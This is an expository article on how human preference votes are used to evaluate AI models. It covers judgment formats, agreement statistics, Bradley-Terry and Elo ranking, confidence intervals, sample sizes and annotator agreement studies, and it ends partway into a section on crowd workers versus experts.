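# Human Preference Judgments in AI Evaluation and How Far They Can Be Trusted

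## What people are asked to judge, and how agreement is measured

Human preference evaluation compares AI models by showing people the models' answers and recording which ones they prefer. These people may be annotators, whom a laboratory or research group recruits and instructs, or voters, who are members of the public that type their own prompts into a website and choose between the replies. Developers and researchers use the choices to rank models, decide on releases, and check automatic judges, AI models that evaluate answers in place of a person. Whether the choices can be trusted for these purposes depends partly on what question the people answered and how often others would have answered it the same way.

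### Why open-ended answers need a human judge

Many tests of AI models involve no human judgment, because an answer key can settle a multiple-choice question and a program can run a piece of code to see whether it works. Other requests can't be checked this way. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical example, in which a user asks for business etiquette norms in Japan and two chatbots reply with seven points each. Answer A recommends dark suits, a few phrases of Japanese, and taking a business card with both hands. Answer B leaves out clothing but explains that meetings are formal and hierarchical, that communication is indirect, and that a guest should avoid slurping. Both answers are fluent and on topic. Counting the words each one shares with a reference answer would be of little use, since a good reply could share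 almost none of them.

Fixed tests can also miss differences that users notice. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation, with Vicuna-13B, a version further trained on chat transcripts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, LLaMA scored 47.0 and Vicuna 52.1. When GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions out of ten, LLaMA scored 2.61 and Vicuna 6.39. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human preference directly measures a chatbot's usefulness in open-ended conversation. That conclusion is fair if usefulness means giving answers users like, but less clearly so if it also means giving true ones.

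### Judgment formats

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees one prompt with two answers (together, an item) and says which answer is better. Chatbot Arena, a live voting platform built by Zheng and colleagues, uses this format. A voter writes a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the voter learns their names only after choosing. The format comes from an old idea in psychology that people compare two things more reliably than they grade one alone. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale with five positions, from "much better" on one side through "about the same" to "much better" on the other. The translation judged worse receives a penalty of one or two points.

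The drawback of comparing systems in pairs is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. In the translation contest described in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), annotators typically judged 18 systems per language pair, and comparing each of these with every other would mean 153 pairs of systems. Evaluators therefore spread their labels thinly and use a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, to estimate one strength per system from the comparisons they have. A public dataset of votes used in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) has 140,000 labels across more than 1,200 pairs of models, or fewer than 120 per pair on average.

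If the form has no tie button, a person who sees no difference must still pick a side, and that pick is recorded the same way as a firm preference. If there is a tie button, the analyst can keep ties as a third label, count each as half a win for each side, or drop them. Some platforms add a "both bad" button to separate pairs of equally useless answers from pairs of equally good ones.

The treatment of ties can greatly change measured agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on 63% of first-turn judgments when ties counted as a label, and on 81% when ties were left out. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference among experts comparing AI-written research reports, with 55.0% agreement when a tie against a win counts as a disagreement and 82.9% when it earns half credit. The second figure is too high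 for the stated rule, because half credit on the 45% of judgments in disagreement could add at most 22.5 points, bringing agreement to 77.5%. The recalculation must have been more lenient than described or have used different data.

A multi-response judgment compares three or more answers at once. Hwang and colleagues gave each expert a question and three reports, and the expert awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers then split each ranking into its three pairs, so 200 rankings became 600 pairwise judgments. These pairs carry less information than 600 separate comparisons would, because if an expert ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Asking only for the best answer is quicker but doesn't show how the other answers rank.

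Annotators can also score each answer on its own. This stays manageable with many systems, since 18 systems need only 18 scores per prompt, and it can show that even the best answer in a set is bad. But annotators may interpret the scale differently. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007), annotators rated how much of the original meaning a translation kept, choosing from "none", "little", "much", "most" and "all". They had no instructions on how to quantify meaning, and many made up their own rules or used the scale to rank the translations in front of them. Researchers often standardise each person's scores to correct for strict and lenient annotators, but this cannot fix differences in how people understand the scale.

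Marking errors is the most laborious format. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for translation, an annotator highlights every error and gives it a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets the weights at 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Song and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two English versions of a Chinese news item on tourism in Singapore. One version gets 6 points, for a major error (rendering the coronavirus literally as "new crown") and a minor slip in grammar. The other wins with only 3 points, for three minor errors. The marks show why it won, which a vote alone would not, but choosing between versions side by side took annotators about 60% less time than marking errors. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise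 in which the annotator marks errors and their severity without sorting them into types, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

### Where the practice came from

Most of these formats come from machine translation, where a sentence also has many acceptable renderings. Formal human ratings there go back at least to the ALPAC report, a US review of the field in 1966. WMT, a yearly translation contest that began in 2006, started with five-point scales. A year later, Callison-Burch and colleagues tried ranking alongside them and found that annotators ranked faster and agreed more. Ranking was the official measure from 2008 to 2016. The contest then moved to scores from 0 to 100, a change that *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) attributes to the growing number of pairs. Error marking followed, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two such methods,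 MQM and ESA, as the contest's de facto gold standards. Chatbot evaluation went back to pairwise votes in 2023, when Chatbot Arena collected around 30,000 in its first month.

The three uses of the data are also older than chatbots. Contests have always ranked systems. Microsoft has used 0–100 human scores to decide whether to ship a translation system, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*. In 2007, Callison-Burch and colleagues treated human judgments as authoritative and graded eleven automatic metrics against them, much as researchers now grade automatic judges.

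### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two people who choose at random will match some of the time, and more often if both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two annotators judge the same pairs and agree on 63% of them, and each chooses "A" 40% of the time, "B" 40% and "tie" 20%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "A" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs, "B" on another 16%, and "tie" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 36%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.63 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.42.

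The same 63% agreement can give other values of kappa. If the two never used the tie label and split their choices evenly between A and B, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa only 0.26. Some researchers fix the chance level in advance instead of calculating it from the labels. Callison-Burch and colleagues set it at one third for any comparison with three possible outcomes, which would give a kappa of 0.445 for 63% agreement, however rarely anyone declared a tie. A published kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which chance level was used.

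Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with gaps in the data, so it suits projects where each person judges only some of the items. It also lets the analyst treat some disagreements as worse than others. In the example above, suppose 25 of the 37 points of disagreement are a tie against a win, and the other 12 are reversals, where the two annotators pick opposite winners. If every mismatch counts equally, alpha is about 0.42, the same as kappa. If a tie against a win counts as half a reversal, alpha rises to about 0.49.

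When two annotators label everything, alpha and Cohen's kappa coincide only if the annotators use each label at the same rate as each other and the sample is large. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls the two mathematically equivalent in this case, which is slightly too strong. Alpha pools both annotators' labels to calculate chance agreement, while kappa keeps them separate, so opposite leanings raise kappa slightly. If one annotator chose A 50% of the time and B 30%, and the other did the reverse, kappa would rise to 0.44 while alpha stayed at 0.42.

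Chance correction matters most when two judges have different tie rates. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) evaluated automatic judges and gave half credit whenever one side declared a tie and the other picked a winner. The human annotators declared ties on 23% of items. Under that rule, a program that always answered "tie" would get full credit on those items and half credit on the rest, for a score of 61.5%. A program that tossed a coin between A and B would score 50%, and chance correction would reduce both scores to zero.

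Researchers have not settled on a threshold for good agreement. A widely copied scale from 1977 labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", which would include the worked example. Content analysts, who code texts for social research, commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. James advises reporting a confidence interval with the coefficient and examining where the disagreements occur.

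### Agreement and correctness

A high coefficient shows that annotators apply a standard consistently, but the standard may still be wrong. In the etiquette example, answer B warns against slurping, although slurping noodles is normal table manners in Japan. Two annotators who did not know this could both prefer B for its extra detail and would agree perfectly despite B's mistake.

Freitag and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English contest, crowd workers' scores ranked one human translation ninth, behind eight machine systems. When professional translators marked errors in the same texts, that translation ranked second, behind another human translation, with an average penalty of 3.62 points against 5.03 for the best machine. Professionals can also be wrong, but a separate group of them, scoring on a simple 0–6 scale, also ranked the two human translations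 highest. Collecting more scores from the same crowd would have made the original ranking more precise but not more accurate.

Low agreement is ambiguous too, because it can come from careless work, vague instructions, or people wanting different things. Hwang and colleagues had experts rank reports overall and rate separate qualities of each one. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Better training might make the two agree more, but only if the trainers decided for them what makes a report good.

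### Three meanings of calibration

Writers on evaluation use the word "calibration" for at least three separate questions.

- **Do predicted win probabilities match what people choose?** A 100-point lead on the Elo scale, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, implies that the stronger model should win about 64% of decided comparisons. If it wins 55% of them, the prediction is badly calibrated, even if the order of the models is right.
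- **Do an automatic judge's scores match human labels?** A judge that gives 8 out of 10 to answers people rate at 6 may still rank the answers correctly. Its scores would mislead anyone who used them to decide whether an answer was good enough.
- **Does people's reliance on an evaluation match its reliability?** This concerns the reader of the score. A developer who switches models over a difference that could easily be noise is relying on the evaluation too much, and one who ignores a large lead that keeps reappearing on the developer's own kind of task is relying on it too little.

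An evaluation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a leaderboard might predict the next thousand votes almost perfectly, but a hospital that read its scores as a measure of medical accuracy would be using them for something the voters never judged.

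## What statistical theory says about ranking models from votes

A leaderboard ranks dozens of models, but each vote compares only two of them on one prompt. Some pairs receive hundreds of votes and others very few. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes up for the scarce comparisons by relating a model's place on the leaderboard to its chance of winning a vote.

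### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

Call each system's strength s. When A meets B, the odds of A winning are e^(sA − sB) to 1, so the win probability is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sA − sB))

Two models of equal strength should each win 50% of the time against each other. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%) and B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at 2.25 to 1 (69%). This lets a leaderboard compare two models that voters have never judged against each other.

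To estimate the strengths, the analyst looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is a product over all pairs of models:

L = product of P(A beats B)^(A's wins over B) × P(B beats A)^(B's wins over A)

L is maximised when the fitted strengths predict as many wins for each model as it actually had. With only two models and 60 wins for A in 100 votes, the fitted probability that A wins must be 60%, so sA − sB = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

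Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 60% win rate becomes a lead of about 70 points, and 55% becomes about 35. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 1,000 points to every score doesn't change the predictions. The model doesn't allow for ties, so analysts who want to keep them as a separate outcome need an extension that makes ties more likely when two models' strengths are nearly equal.

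### Why platforms fit all the votes together

In chess, a player's Elo score changes after every game:

new score = old score + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted chance of winning, and k sets the size of each adjustment. Unfortunately, the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B start at 1,000 points, k is 32, and each wins one of two votes. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and becomes the favourite, so losing the second vote lowers its rating by 17.5 points, to 998.5. If A loses first, it finishes at 1,001.5 with the same record.

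Elo ratings depend on the order of games, which chess federations accept because players improve and decline. Roland Daynauth, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, points out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* that AI models don't change between releases and can play many games at once. The order in which their votes arrive is therefore arbitrary. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated after each vote never settles on a final value. Such a score can track a model whose strength is changing, but if models' strengths are fixed, only a fit to all the votes will converge on them.

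Chatbot Arena updated Elo scores after each vote until December 2023, then switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS, the research group that ran the platform, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the switch produced more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals. *SciArena* (2025) describes a voting platform for questions about scientific literature that also uses a Bradley-Terry model, because Elo scores are sensitive to the order of votes. Leaderboards still often call Bradley-Terry results "Elo scores", although they share only the Elo scale.

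### Reweighting unevenly sampled pairs

Platforms don't show all pairs of models equally often. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce uncertainty. In a simulation built from 213,576 past votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the overall scores, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

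Chiang and colleagues correct for uneven pairing by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would show that pair. If A meets B in 10% of votes and A meets C in 2%, each vote on A and C counts five times as much as each vote on A and B. The fit estimates the scores that would result if every pair were equally common.

If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the weights would be unnecessary, since any mix of pairs would give the same strengths with enough votes. They would also do some harm by giving a few votes on rare pairs a lot of influence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model is wrong, an unweighted fit leans towards the common pairs, so two platforms with identical voters could publish different rankings even with unlimited votes. LMArena, the company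 that Chatbot Arena became (now called Arena), released ranking code that includes a reweighting step for models with fewer votes.

### What a confidence interval covers

If model A wins 550 of 1,000 votes against model B, its estimated lead is 35 Elo points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 57. If someone collected votes in the same way many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the lead that unlimited votes would show. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many votes.

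Chiang and colleagues calculate their intervals with a "sandwich" formula, which stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. This guarantee applies only to the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, so the predictions those scores make for a particular pair of models can still be inaccurate.

Ranks need more care than scores, because a model's rank depends on every other model's score. On a leaderboard of 50 models with separate 95% intervals, an average of two or three intervals will miss the model's true score. Chiang and colleagues therefore also calculate wider intervals that should all contain the true scores at once. LMArena publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) compared these spreads with stricter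 ones that limit the chance of any error on the board. The stricter spreads were the same for about half the models and wider for the rest.

The range of possible ranks for a model can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues examined Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. Readers had almost no statistical reason to choose the first model on that leaderboard over the tenth.

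Two models can be statistically distinguishable even when the intervals around their scores overlap. If the scores are 15 points apart and each has a margin of error of 10 points, with independent errors, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, which is smaller than the gap.

All of these intervals measure only the random variation in which votes were collected. They don't account for who votes, which prompts voters bring, or whether the preferred answer is true. The usual formulas also treat votes as independent, so 200 votes from one person count the same as one vote each from 200 people.

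### Rankings of three or more answers

When people judge more than two responses at once, analysts often use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of best picks. Each AI model has a weight w = e^s, where s is its score. The chance that its answer comes first is its weight divided by the total weight of all the answers on offer. The same rule then gives the chances for second place among the remaining answers. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) also applies the first-place rule to data in which people name only their favourite.

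If three answers A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the Plackett-Luce model gives the ranking A-B-C a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the reverse ranking a probability of 1/6 × 2/5, or 1/15. Three rankings put A above B: A-B-C (1/3), A-C-B (1/6) and C-A-B (1/10). Their probabilities add up to 60%, which is also the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for A beating B with weights of 3 and 2. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) shows that Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairs, so the two models agree for any weights.

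The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which uses the model to rank optimisation programs, lists this assumption along with the model's inability to represent cycles. The assumption can fail when two answers are nearly identical. For example, people might pick A and B equally often before a third answer, almost a copy of A, is added. With three equal weights, Plackett-Luce predicts that each answer will get a third of first places, but people would probably split A's half between the two copies and leave B with its half.

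Splitting rankings into pairs, as Hwang and colleagues did with their experts' medals, makes a dataset look larger than it is. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) calls this conversion rank-breaking. Four answers form six pairs, so 100 rankings of four answers yield 600 pairs, but the pairs from one ranking aren't independent. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, while four answers have only 24 possible orders, because the other 40 outcomes contain a cycle, which a ranking can't contain.

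Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent, so 100 rankings give less precision than 600 independent comparisons. If the four answers are equally good and the ranking is random, each answer is equally likely to beat none, one, two or three of the others, and its number of wins has a variance of 1.25. With three independent coin tosses, the variance would be 0.75. Because the variance is 5/3 as large, the 600 pairs give about as much precision as 360 independent comparisons. Software that treats all 600 as independent produces confidence intervals that are too narrow by a factor of about 1.3.

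A cautious analyst could keep only pairs that have no answer in common, which leaves two per ranking, or 200 in all. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that such pairs are independent under Plackett-Luce. Even so, 200 may overstate the number of independent comparisons, because both pairs in a ranking come from the same person and the same prompt, and someone who misreads the question will misjudge everything in the set.

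OpenAI ran into this dependence when it trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and OpenAI used their rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the pairs within a ranking were so correlated that shuffling them together as separate data points made the reward model overfit after one pass through the data. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from a prompt as one unit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging within each prompt stops prompts with more answers from dominating, since nine answers make 36 pairs and four make six.

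### How many votes a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model B is better than model A, and B's true win rate against A is 1/2 + δ, where δ is the preference margin. If the models are close and there are n independent votes with no ties, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n.

A test at the 5% significance level declares a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that threshold 90% of the time, the true rate must lie a further 1.28 standard errors beyond it. So:

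δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. At δ = 0.06, a win rate of 56%, the formula gives 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 votes.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Elo-scale gap | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 7 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 14 | 6,575 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 35 | 1,052 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 42 | 731 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 70 | 263 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 147 | 66 |

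These are votes with a winner. Ties add to the bill, and they are most common when models are close.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a 50-vote pilot in which B wins 56% of the votes, which implies that a proper test needs 731. Lee advises reporting a comparison as underpowered if it is not possible to collect enough votes, since a failure to find a difference is then no evidence that the models are equal. That advice is sound, but a pilot of 50 votes is a poor guide to the size of the full study. Its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be fewer than 70 votes or more than any study could collect. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would matter in practice and plan a study large enough to detect it.

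#### Margins on Arena and MT-Bench

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, and to 15 pairs on MT-Bench, the fixed set of test questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Most pairs were easy to separate. The median margin was 0.321 on Arena, which would take 26 votes to detect, and 0.285 on MT-Bench, which would take 32. Six Arena pairs (17.6%) and three MT-Bench pairs (20%) were harder, with margins of 0.10 or less.

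Lee mistakenly states that margins of at most 0.10 imply 500 or more votes. The formula gives 263 votes at 0.10, and more than 500 only for margins below about 0.073. The 500 figure comes from the six close Arena pairs, whose median margin of 0.072 implies 506 votes. For the three close MT-Bench pairs, the median margin was 0.037 and the requirement was 1,878 votes.

Lee also argues that a curated benchmark like MT-Bench produces larger margins than open-ended voting, but the study's figures don't support this. MT-Bench's margins were smaller at the median, the lower quartile and the tenth percentile, and with so few pairs the differences could be chance. Lee's other evidence is that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so ordinary voting noise counted as variation between prompts.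 Adding between-prompt and within-prompt variation together lowers the ratio to roughly 1.3. Curated questions may still give a clearer signal per vote, but this study doesn't establish that.

Close pairs are also a problem outside chat. Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of votes on AI-made images, and in 41% of model pairs on BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code they judge. Some of these comparisons had only ten votes. A win rate from ten votes has a standard error of about 0.16, so many of them may have been counted as close, or not close, by chance.

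Independence between votes matters a great deal when margins are small. If every pair of votes had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of votes could provide more information than 1,000 independent ones, and a margin of 0.05 requires 1,052. Lee found practically no correlation among votes on the same prompt, but this was bound to happen because nearly every prompt had only one vote. The check also doesn't cover correlation among repeated votes from the same person.

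#### Whether clever allocation can save votes

If B's margin is about the same size on every type of prompt, such as coding or travel advice, an evaluator with a fixed budget of votes gains little by choosing how to divide them among the types. A vote on type i, where B's margin is δi, carries information roughly in proportion to δi². Ni votes on each type therefore give a total roughly proportional to the sum of Ni × δi², which depends almost entirely on the total number of votes when the margins are similar in size.

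Lee's main theorem covers an evaluator who doesn't know which types of prompt the models differ on. Giving some types extra votes leaves fewer for the others, where the difference might lie. Lee proves that allocating votes in proportion to how common each type is has the best worst case, up to a constant factor. Lee presents this as a result about signal spread across many prompts, but the worst case in the proof is a difference confined to a single type. When the signal is evenly spread, the simple sum already shows that favoring some types gains nothing.

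The exception is when the difference is concentrated in a few types and there are enough votes to find them. Lee's two-stage method collects a few votes on every type, keeps the 10% to 30% with the largest observed margins, and collects the rest there. In Lee's tests, which resampled existing votes, the method brought no average improvement on Arena and sometimes made detection less likely. On MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs.

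The method also answers a narrower question. If the second stage uses only coding prompts, it can show that two models differ at coding, but not which one users would prefer overall. This is consistent with the savings that Chiang and colleagues found, because those came from choosing which models to compare while users still chose the prompts.

### When the assumptions fail

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number describes a model's strength on every prompt. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to Elo leads of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only a rough estimate, but the gap is far too large to be noise. A single score averages over these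 topics, so it depends on how many voters ask about Python and how many about films.

The Bradley-Terry model also rules out cycles, which can arise even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three AI models A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same strength and so predicts 50% for every pair instead of the actual two-thirds majority.

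Mixed preferences cause trouble even without a cycle. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when an analyst fits one set of strengths to comparisons from people with different tastes. They proved that if all pairs are equally common and data are unlimited, the resulting order is that of a Borda count, an election method in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. They studied reward models, but the same mathematics applies to leaderboards.

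A numerical case from their proof translates into 100 voters:

- 60 voters rank A first, then B, then C.
- 30 voters rank B first, then C, then A.
- 10 voters rank C first, then B, then A.

If everyone votes on every pair, A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 90 to 10. A is the first choice of a majority and wins both of its contests. But A has 120 wins, B has 130 and C has 50. The fitted strengths must reproduce these totals, and because every pair of models has the same number of votes, a model with more wins gets a higher strength. B therefore comes first, about 25 Elo points ahead of A. If C leaves the leaderboard, only the votes between A and B remain, and A leads by 70 points, even though no voter has changed their mind about either model.

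Without reweighting, the result in the same example would depend on how often the platform showed each pair. If it showed A against B twice as often as the other pairs, A would finish about 15 points ahead of B. Because the scores also depend on third models, developers could manipulate a leaderboard by adding models to it.

Whether B deserves first place is a matter of judgment. A company choosing one assistant for all its staff might reasonably prefer B, because almost everyone finds it acceptable, while 40 people put A last. But votes can't show how much the choice matters to each person. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the example, A is worth 10 points to its supporters and nothing to everyone else, so it averages 6 points, compared with 2.8 for B. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone. The two orders agree if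 people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same random pattern for every option, but that condition excludes a model that some people love and others can't stand.

A Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall to 70 wins and A would come first with 120, ahead of C with 110. Hiding the models' names until after the vote makes such voting harder but does not address sincere differences in taste, which *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) examines on Arena, partly through the language of each vote.

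### Four ranking methods compared

No method can be faithful to every pattern of votes, so the choice of method can change the ranking. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko, which like Elo comes from chess, tracks the uncertainty of each score and adjusts uncertain scores more. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a comparison, and the method ranks models by how much time the walkers spend at each.

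The researchers used 244,978 votes on 57 models from Chatbot Arena, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. They also used SLAM, a smaller dataset of their own with 2,858 comparisons of 11 models and nearly equal numbers of comparisons per model. In one test, they took sets of three models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third, and checked whether the ranking kept that order. In another, they fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and scored its predictions for the rest from 0 to 1.

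| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the methods predicted almost equally well. On Arena, Bradley-Terry was best at keeping the order and Elo was best at predicting votes. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its results changed with the value of k and some SLAM ranks remained unstable even after averaging over 1,000 random vote orders. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small or balanced datasets and Glicko for large, uneven ones.

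The case for Glicko is weaker than that advice suggests, because on the uneven Arena data it kept far fewer sets of three models in order than Bradley-Terry did. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower prediction score to overrating models that win most of their votes, such as GPT-4 Turbo. But an unweighted Bradley-Terry fit must match each model's total wins in its training data, so it can't exaggerate a model's overall record there. The errors may instead come from particular opponents or from the handling of ties.

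A new model can reach the top of a leaderboard after a few early wins. Glicko guards against this by tracking the uncertainty in each model's rating, and a Bradley-Terry leaderboard can do much the same by showing a wide range of possible ranks for a new model until it receives more votes.

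## How often annotators agree when they judge the same answers

A 60% win rate could mean that 60% of people firmly prefer one model's answers, or that most people can barely tell the answers apart. To find out which, researchers need several people to judge the same item, or one person to judge it twice. Voters on live platforms use their own prompts and rarely judge the same item, so most of the evidence on agreement comes from hired annotators.

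### MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. On the first turn, annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. Second-turn agreement was similar, at 67% and 82%. Random guessing would give 33% and 50%, respectively.

The higher figures exclude ties, which reduces the published first-turn count from 721 votes to 479. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that in about two thirds of disagreements one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner, and that annotators picked opposite winners about one time in eight.

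Annotators also held many of their choices weakly. When they disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have been deferring to GPT-4, but people with firm preferences would presumably have been willing to change their choices less often.

### Studies with five annotators per item

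Casu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. For each of 20 prompts, they arranged six models' answers in a circle and paired each answer with its two neighbours, which made 120 pairs. Six people judged every pair without knowing which model wrote which answer. The researchers dropped one annotator, who agreed with the others 49% of the time, compared with 56% among the others. For the remaining five, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, and in 63% of the disagreements one annotator called a tie while the other picked a winner. Counting only the cases where both annotators picked a winner, the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.68.

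These coefficients are higher than they would be with the usual labels of A, B and tie, because Casu and colleagues recorded each verdict as the name of the preferred model. With six names and a tie to choose from, chance agreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole study is only about 17%. With the usual labels it would be about 35%, and the same 56% raw agreement would give an alpha of about 0.32. When both annotators picked a side, the published figures imply that they agreed about 74% of the time, which is less than on MT-Bench. Dropping annotators for disagreeing also automatically raises measured agreement, and their disagreement doesn't show whether they were careless or had unusual taste.

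Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected a much larger set of repeated judgments, called UPHELD, in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. Professional script writers composed everyday dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe, and AI models wrote their own versions of individual turns. Five annotators compared each model-written turn with the writer's, rating whether the two matched in content and in style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable way to continue. All five gave the same rating about a quarter of the time, and the average kappa was 0.33.

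Agreement among five people is a demanding standard, because even if each annotator independently gave the most common rating 76% of the time, all five would give it on only 25% of items. The UPHELD ratings also mostly measure resemblance to a human-written turn, so they don't show how often people would disagree about which turn was better. Choosing the better turn may have been harder. In a pilot, annotators could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and the researchers abandoned the comparison.

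### Crowd workers and experts on the same items

If annotators disagree this much, an evaluation's result could depend on whom the evaluator hires. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested this on MultiPref and MT-Bench, two datasets that keep each person's label. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. On MT-Bench, Jha compared votes by the benchmark's creators with votes by the experts they had recruited.

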